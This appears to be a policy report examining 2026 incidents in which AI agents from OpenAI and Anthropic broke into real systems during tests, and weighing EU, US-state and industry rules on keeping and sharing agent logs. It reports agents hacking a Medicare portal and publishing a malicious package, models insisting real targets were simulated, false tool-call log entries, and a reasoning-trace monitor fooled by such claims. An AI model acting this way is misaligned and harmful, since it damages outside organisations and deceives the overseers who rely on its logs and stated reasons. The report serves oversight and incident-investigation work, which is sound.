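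Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not detected the activity either. Without the transcripts, the intrusions would probably have remained unknown, or the victims might eventually have found them and blamed a human hacker.

The July search had also missed a fourth incident, from January. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the search, and the agents overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included the incident. Staff found the set in August while collecting material for an independent review that METR had agreed to carry out. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but the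 July search had also seemed complete.

### Anthropic's second reading

In July Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as an operational failure. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and their reasoning traces repeatedly referred to the real internet as simulated, so Anthropic concluded that they believed it. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

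Anthropic restarted the models at chosen points in the logged runs and altered the evidence they saw. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic made it clearer that it was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

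A second result undermined an encouraging finding from July. An internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, and Anthropic had tentatively taken this as a sign that newer models behaved better. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most runs. The original run was therefore a poor guide to the model's usual behaviour, although the transcript accurately recorded what the model had done that time.

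Anthropic also examined the models' activations, which suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic called this evidence weak, and the conclusions rest mainly on the reruns.

Anthropic also checked whether automatic monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors that can block an action while the agent is running caught them reliably. Another kind, which reads the reasoning traces afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A human reader might make the same mistake, as Anthropic did in July. A monitor that judged the actions separately from the stated reasons would be less prone to it.

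The company used the logs to build a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so these figures are hard to apply to real situations.

Outsiders can check part of this work. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, but in July it withheld the others to protect the organisations involved. Its agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks, was broader than OpenAI's. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees who were free to share confidential information. But nearly everything public about how the models reasoned comes from Anthropic's own reading, which it has already revised once. The revision makes its account more credible,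 because the new version was less flattering to the company.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregated figures rather than patients' records. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the breach may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

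Neither side noticed at the time. OpenAI found the activity in August, when the attack on Hugging Face led it to review its earlier training and test runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the later timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November after a senator requested them:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally.
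- On 10 September, at 2.42 in the morning, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, staff saw the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September, the agency confirmed that the security flaw existed.
- It took nine days from the email for the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator to hear of the incident.

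The first technical conversation between OpenAI and the agency took place on 22 September, according to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare*. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach two days later. Press reports usually give the delay before notification as 84 days, but it was 83 on Australian time because the access happened early on 19 June in Canberra.

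More than half of the delay passed before OpenAI knew, and the company chose to wait the remaining 29 days or so. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that summarises OpenAI's statement, reports that the company wanted to give agencies a detailed account at the end of its investigation. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The email to Services Australia was short and already contained the main facts, so it is hard to see why it needed four weeks.

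Australian officials had less information than OpenAI throughout. The portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests, according to Albanese, but nobody at the agency had raised an alarm. He said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach. It is unclear how much the portal recorded. In September, forensic investigators still had to establish which files the agent had written to an internal server and whether it had interacted with other systems.

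OpenAI told the agency that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records or personal information. It offered to brief the agency and supply supporting evidence. The government also reported no evidence of a wider compromise. The government's finding would support OpenAI's more strongly if it came from the government's own logs rather than OpenAI's, but the public accounts do not make clear which logs the government used.

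Without OpenAI's help, Transluce, an independent AI research group, identified three other related episodes in May and June in which agents had probed websites for weaknesses. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, the data site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Transluce saw no evidence that the probing had succeeded, and it directly linked only the Data USA and Australian episodes to agents that it attributed to OpenAI. The outside evidence was enough to detect suspicious behaviour, but it was weaker for identifying whose agents were responsible.

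The documents tabled in November are mostly about who knew what and when. They do not answer the forensic questions.

### Missing, unread or out of reach

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | January, and from April | 18 June |
| When the developer realised | 20 July | 24 July; August for the January case | By 12 August |
| What led to the discovery | An alert, then a comparison of stolen credentials | OpenAI's disclosure, then preparations for METR's review | A review after the Hugging Face attack |
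| Had the affected organisation noticed? | Yes | Not the two Anthropic reached in July | No |
| Main gaps in the record | Times of actions, activity lost in resets, some false entries | Few reported | Unclear what the portal logged |

Missing logs were the smallest obstacle to investigating these incidents. The transcripts still existed months later, unlike the cockpit recording of the near-collision at San Francisco. But the sample is biased, because Anthropic and OpenAI found the older incidents by searching their logs and would have missed any that weren't logged.

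Until July, the main obstacle was that nobody had searched the transcripts for this kind of incident. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it found three cases in about a day. OpenAI also had a different problem, because its staff had read some of the evidence in June and thought it unimportant. An alert is useful only if its recipient has the authority and knowledge to stop the run.

After an air crash, investigators know to look for the recorder. An AI agent can enter a system, copy files and finish its task without anyone noticing, so a log that people open only after an accident may never be opened. Airlines solved a similar problem with flight data monitoring. The equivalent for AI agents would be software that checks every run for simple signs, such as contact with an outside address during a test meant to be offline. Anthropic's first scan of its 481 million transcripts did roughly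 this, but only afterwards.

Once the companies had read their logs, the obstacle was that only they held them. Services Australia could not have read OpenAI's transcript on 12 August because it did not know the transcript existed. In the Hugging Face incident, METR needed OpenAI's agreement to see the transcripts, and it got the fuller set because OpenAI was willing to supply it. Neither company was required to give METR access.

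The discoveries also depended on what each company chose to publish. If OpenAI had told Hugging Face privately in July and said nothing in public, Anthropic would have had no obvious reason to search its old tests that week, and the organisations its models had entered might still not know.

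## Rules and proposals for keeping and sharing AI logs

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves how long to keep the transcripts of the 2026 incidents and which outsiders could read them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the main law that would take some of these decisions away from developers. It requires logs from AI systems it classes as "high-risk", but this requirement will not apply before December 2027 and would probably not have covered the agents in any of the 2026 incidents.

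### What high-risk systems must record

Under the Act, high-risk systems are either stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, or AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act places duties on the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market, and on the "deployer", the organisation that uses it.

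*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people notice when a system may have become dangerous or has changed substantially, and let the provider and deployer monitor it in use. The article specifies what the log must contain for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd by comparing them with a database. That log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. A court could use it to find out who approved a wrongful match, but not why the software matched two different faces.

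For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out what to record from its risk assessment and the system's purpose, according to the appliedAI Institute. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out that the AI Act does not prescribe fields for an agent's tool calls, its writes to memory, or its delegation of part of a task to another agent. Two providers of similar agents could therefore keep very different logs and both comply with the Act. By contrast, the American flight recorder rule of 1957 named five readings, so an inspector could check whether a recorder stored them.

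Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months would have been too short for one of the 2026 cases. Anthropic's earliest incident took place in January, and its staff found the transcripts in August, by which time a company that deleted its logs after exactly six months would have destroyed them. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a similar problem with slow attacks, in which somebody plants false information in an agent's memory a little at a time. The first log entries may be gone by the time anyone recognises the attack.

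National authorities will be able to read these logs. Article 21 obliges a provider to give them access on a reasoned request.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus came into force, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that systems already on the market may also get a grace period.

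### Reports of serious incidents

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers send reports to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*.

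The first report can be incomplete, but the provider must then investigate. Under the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, the provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect later analysis, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A rule like this might have helped METR's investigators, who could not run the model behind most of the July attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI may have had good safety reasons, but an outside authority could at least have asked for a copy that investigators could use under supervision.

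Pustozerova and colleagues read Article 73 as applying from 2 August 2026, despite the postponement of the logging duties. If they are right, providers may have to explain incidents for more than a year before the law requires them to keep the evidence. This gap may rarely matter in practice, because Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the postponement as covering obligations for high-risk systems generally, which might include reporting.

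### General-purpose models and agents

The Act has no separate category for AI agents, so an agent is high-risk only if its intended use is high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would have to keep logs, but the builders' merchant's payment agent almost certainly would not, even though it could lose £48,000 in one night.

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can be used for many different tasks. Developers of those that pose a "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and Pustozerova and colleagues consider its commitment on incident reporting the most detailed EU instrument on the subject. According to the code, developers cannot rely on reconstructing an incident afterwards, which is a reason to decide in advance what to log. Ezell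 and colleagues found that under the code's third draft, developers were to provide the chain of events and an analysis of root causes, but that the EU had not described how to do such an analysis or what information to base it on.

These are the European rules most relevant to the 2026 incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic both develop models of this kind. It is less clear how the rules apply to a research model that a company has never released and uses only in its own tests.

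### Technical standards

A technical standard could supply the list of log contents that the AI Act lacks. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have been drafting one on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Pustozerova and colleagues discuss two others, ISO/IEC 8200 on making AI systems controllable from outside and ISO/IEC 42105 on human oversight. They conclude that no standard yet covers the reporting of security incidents involving AI agents.

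Their own proposal draws on 23 experts and goes further than the list by Ezell and colleagues in three ways. It includes every read from and write to an agent's memory, so investigators can find out when somebody tampered with it. It records who delegated what to whom, so investigators can trace a breach to its origin. It covers the messages between agents, which were the most important evidence about the July attack on Hugging Face.

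The industry is also working on ways to prove that a log is authentic. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it had taken on TRACE, a specification that the company OPAQUE developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and TII. TRACE concerns "hardware-attested" records, for which a processor signs a statement of which software it is running, using a key that the software cannot read. An investigator who checks the signature can tell whether a record came from the expected recording software or a modified version, but not whether that software was storing the right things.

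### Reporting laws in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that these laws arguably would not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

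Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It has two further conditions, and an incident has to meet all of them:

- It must happen outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met this condition, because ExploitGym was a test of hacking and not of deception.
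- It must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They thought this the hardest to satisfy, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

They were also unsure about the deception, but they were writing in July, a month before METR's investigators reported the false tool-call entries. Those entries make it easier to argue that there was deception, but do little to show an increased risk of catastrophe.

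A developer therefore has to judge whether an incident was deceptive and how dangerous it was before it knows whether it must report it. It often cannot judge this without the kind of investigation that a report might prompt. Even when a report is required, the laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena would lower the reporting threshold and include unreleased models. They would also let agencies update the list of reportable events and give them investigative powers to obtain the details.

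### The SAFE proposal

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, a group of companies published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) through the Linux Foundation for comment. The group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, had formed on 27 July. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft. SAFE would collect confidential reports, look for failures that recur across companies and publish recommendations. No single company would control its findings.

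The members would include AI developers, organisations that use AI models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Government agencies could take part as observers but would have no control. Members would report an incident if an AI system entered or exploited somebody else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses.

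The draft is much more specific than Article 12 about evidence. Members would preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. The deadlines, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report, are:

- as soon as possible, notify the affected organisations
- within 72 hours, notify customers whose data has credibly been exposed
- within four business days, send SAFE a confidential first report
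- within 30 days, publish a preliminary factual report where appropriate
- within 90 days, report on repairs

Anthropic would have met the early deadlines in July, because it notified the affected organisations one business day after finding its three incidents and published a report on the fourth. OpenAI would have missed them in the Medicare case, because it told Services Australia about four weeks after documenting the incident.

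The draft also says that believing the environment was simulated does not remove the duty to report. This is sensible, because Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of what its models believed, but nobody disputed that the models had entered real systems.

The proposal may have little effect unless the companies that hold the most relevant logs take part. The alliance had more than 120 members when it published the draft, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Hugging Face, a victim of the July attack, helped write the rules, but they did not bind the company whose agents attacked it.

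### The comparison with NASA's reporting system

The drafters modelled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that aviation investigators can use data from an aircraft's flight recorder, and that for an AI agent the recorder is the "harness", also called the scaffold.

This combines two parts of aviation safety. Accident investigators use flight recorders. NASA's reporting system collects written accounts of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and most of these never led to accidents. The system depends on people volunteering information that recorders would not reveal, so it has to protect them. NASA, rather than the regulator, holds the reports, and it removes the names. The regulator does not use the reports to penalise the people who wrote them, and generally waives penalties for inadvertent violations reported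 in time.

SAFE has no such protection. The newsletter of the technology company TinyFish quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A company that preserved its logs for SAFE might therefore have to hand them to an opponent in a lawsuit. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Cybersecurity firms routinely exchange information about attackers, but a firm takes much less risk by describing someone else's attack than by reporting that its own agent broke into a customer's systems.

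Copying NASA's protections would solve only part of the problem, because they exclude accidents and criminal offences. An agent entering another company's systems without permission is more like an accident than a near miss, and may be a crime. The protections also cover only individuals, so a close equivalent would shield an engineer who reported that a test machine had internet access, but not the engineer's employer.

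### Objections and replies

An AI agent's logs can reveal a lot about its users. An office assistant's log may contain its user's email, and a browsing agent's log may list every page the user visited. Ezell and colleagues observe that public databases of AI incidents usually lack sensitive material, such as reasoning traces, because companies contribute voluntarily. They recommend separating the information that goes into an incident report from the information that developers and deployers keep and give to investigators on request. Most logs would then stay private, as most cockpit recordings do.

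Some providers sell business customers "zero data retention" contracts, under which they do not store prompts or answers after processing them. A hospital or a law firm has good reason to want this, since data that a provider has not stored cannot leak from it. Providers required to log everything would have to break these contracts. The AI Act mostly avoids the conflict by requiring each party to keep only the logs under its own control, so a customer can store the log instead.

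The builders' merchant could easily do that in its scaffold. But many providers show customers only a summary of the reasoning trace, so the full trace would be lost if the provider stored nothing. The provider could encrypt the full trace and send it to the merchant. The merchant would store it without being able to read it, and the provider would decrypt it only for an investigation.

Sharing logs also creates security risks. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned that data could leak through incident reports and that the reporting system could be attacked. A collection of reports about unrepaired flaws, with credentials attached, would be very useful to a criminal. Investigators seldom need the credentials themselves, though. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed to know that the same credentials appeared in both companies' records, and keyed codes like those suggested for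 the merchant's account numbers would have shown this.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets, since a competitor could learn from system prompts, scaffold code and full reasoning traces. This concern is legitimate, but a company can also use it to hide embarrassing facts. Arnold and Llerena propose clear confidentiality rules so that officials can read material without publishing it. They worry equally that information will never leave the agency that received it. Some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, even when the federal government could better act on it.

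Liability is the hardest of these objections to answer. A company that expects its logs to help a plaintiff has a reason to keep fewer. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar effect with risk assessments. If a duty to report arises only from an assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for assessments, a company does better by assessing carelessly or not at all. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements and letting companies anonymise and combine some reports.

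Legal immunity for AI companies would go much further than the protections in aviation. Australia's limits on using cockpit recordings protect the pilots, but the airline remains liable for the crash. People harmed by an AI agent usually have no evidence other than the developer's logs, so barring them from those logs could leave them without a case.

Storing text costs little, and most of the expense is staff time. Somebody has to search the logs, decide what counts as an incident and write the report, and a firm the size of the merchant would struggle to do that in four business days. Arnold and Llerena propose periodic reports for most events. Where a full report would distract a company from containing the problem, they propose a short notice, with details later. The expense also has to be weighed against what people can learn from reports. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard,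 Spence and colleagues argue for reporting systems like those in health care and transport, because many risks of general-purpose models may appear only after release.

### What an investigator can demand

After an air accident, the investigating agency takes the recorders, has them read in a laboratory of its choice and decides what else it needs. In the United States, the NTSB can compel people to testify and produce documents. It is separate from the FAA, which regulates aviation, so it can criticise the FAA as well as the airline, as it did over the length of voice recordings. Engineers from the airline and the manufacturer help because they know the aircraft best, but the NTSB leads the investigation and publishes its own conclusions.

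No body has this combination of powers over an AI developer under the European Act, the three state laws or SAFE. The European AI Office comes closest. It can require documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and propose fines. But it both investigates and regulates, so a transcript that a company gives it may be used as evidence for fining that company. Investigators would also have to examine whether the AI Office itself had missed something, and the office is badly placed to judge its own work.

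| | Who holds the record | Independence | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, after an air accident | The NTSB | Separate from the airline, manufacturer and regulator | The NTSB |
| European authorities | The provider or deployer, with access on request | Separate from the company, but also the regulator | Article 73 requires no public report |
| SAFE, as proposed | The member company | Neutral governance, with companies as members | The company, then SAFE's recommendations |
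| METR at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI | Separate, but present by invitation | METR, after OpenAI could remove non-public information |

AI logs would need different custody arrangements from flight recorders. An aircraft has one or two recorders that an investigator can pick up. An AI activity log may exist in several copies on servers that the developer needs for other work, and the developer knows better than anyone which transcripts matter. OpenAI's staff selected the transcripts that METR's investigators read. An investigator with legal powers could order the company to preserve everything from a given period and then choose what to read. Under a stronger arrangement, the developer would deposit an encrypted copy with a third party soon after each run, so that nobody had to rely on the developer to find the relevant transcripts.

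Independence would also be expensive. METR relied on OpenAI for computing and for the model that read most of the transcripts. A public agency would need its own budget for computing, a model from a different developer and staff who understood both. Arnold and Llerena think governments would probably have to rely on third-party auditors for some of this work. The companies should not choose those auditors, because auditors they chose would have the same reason to soften their reports that METR's investigators acknowledged.

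There is also no settled rule for which country would investigate an incident involving an AI agent. Under the international convention on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. In the Medicare case, the portal was Australian, but an American company had the transcript. The AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with non-EU countries under agreements made for the purpose, but such an agreement does not give Australia a right to see a log in California.
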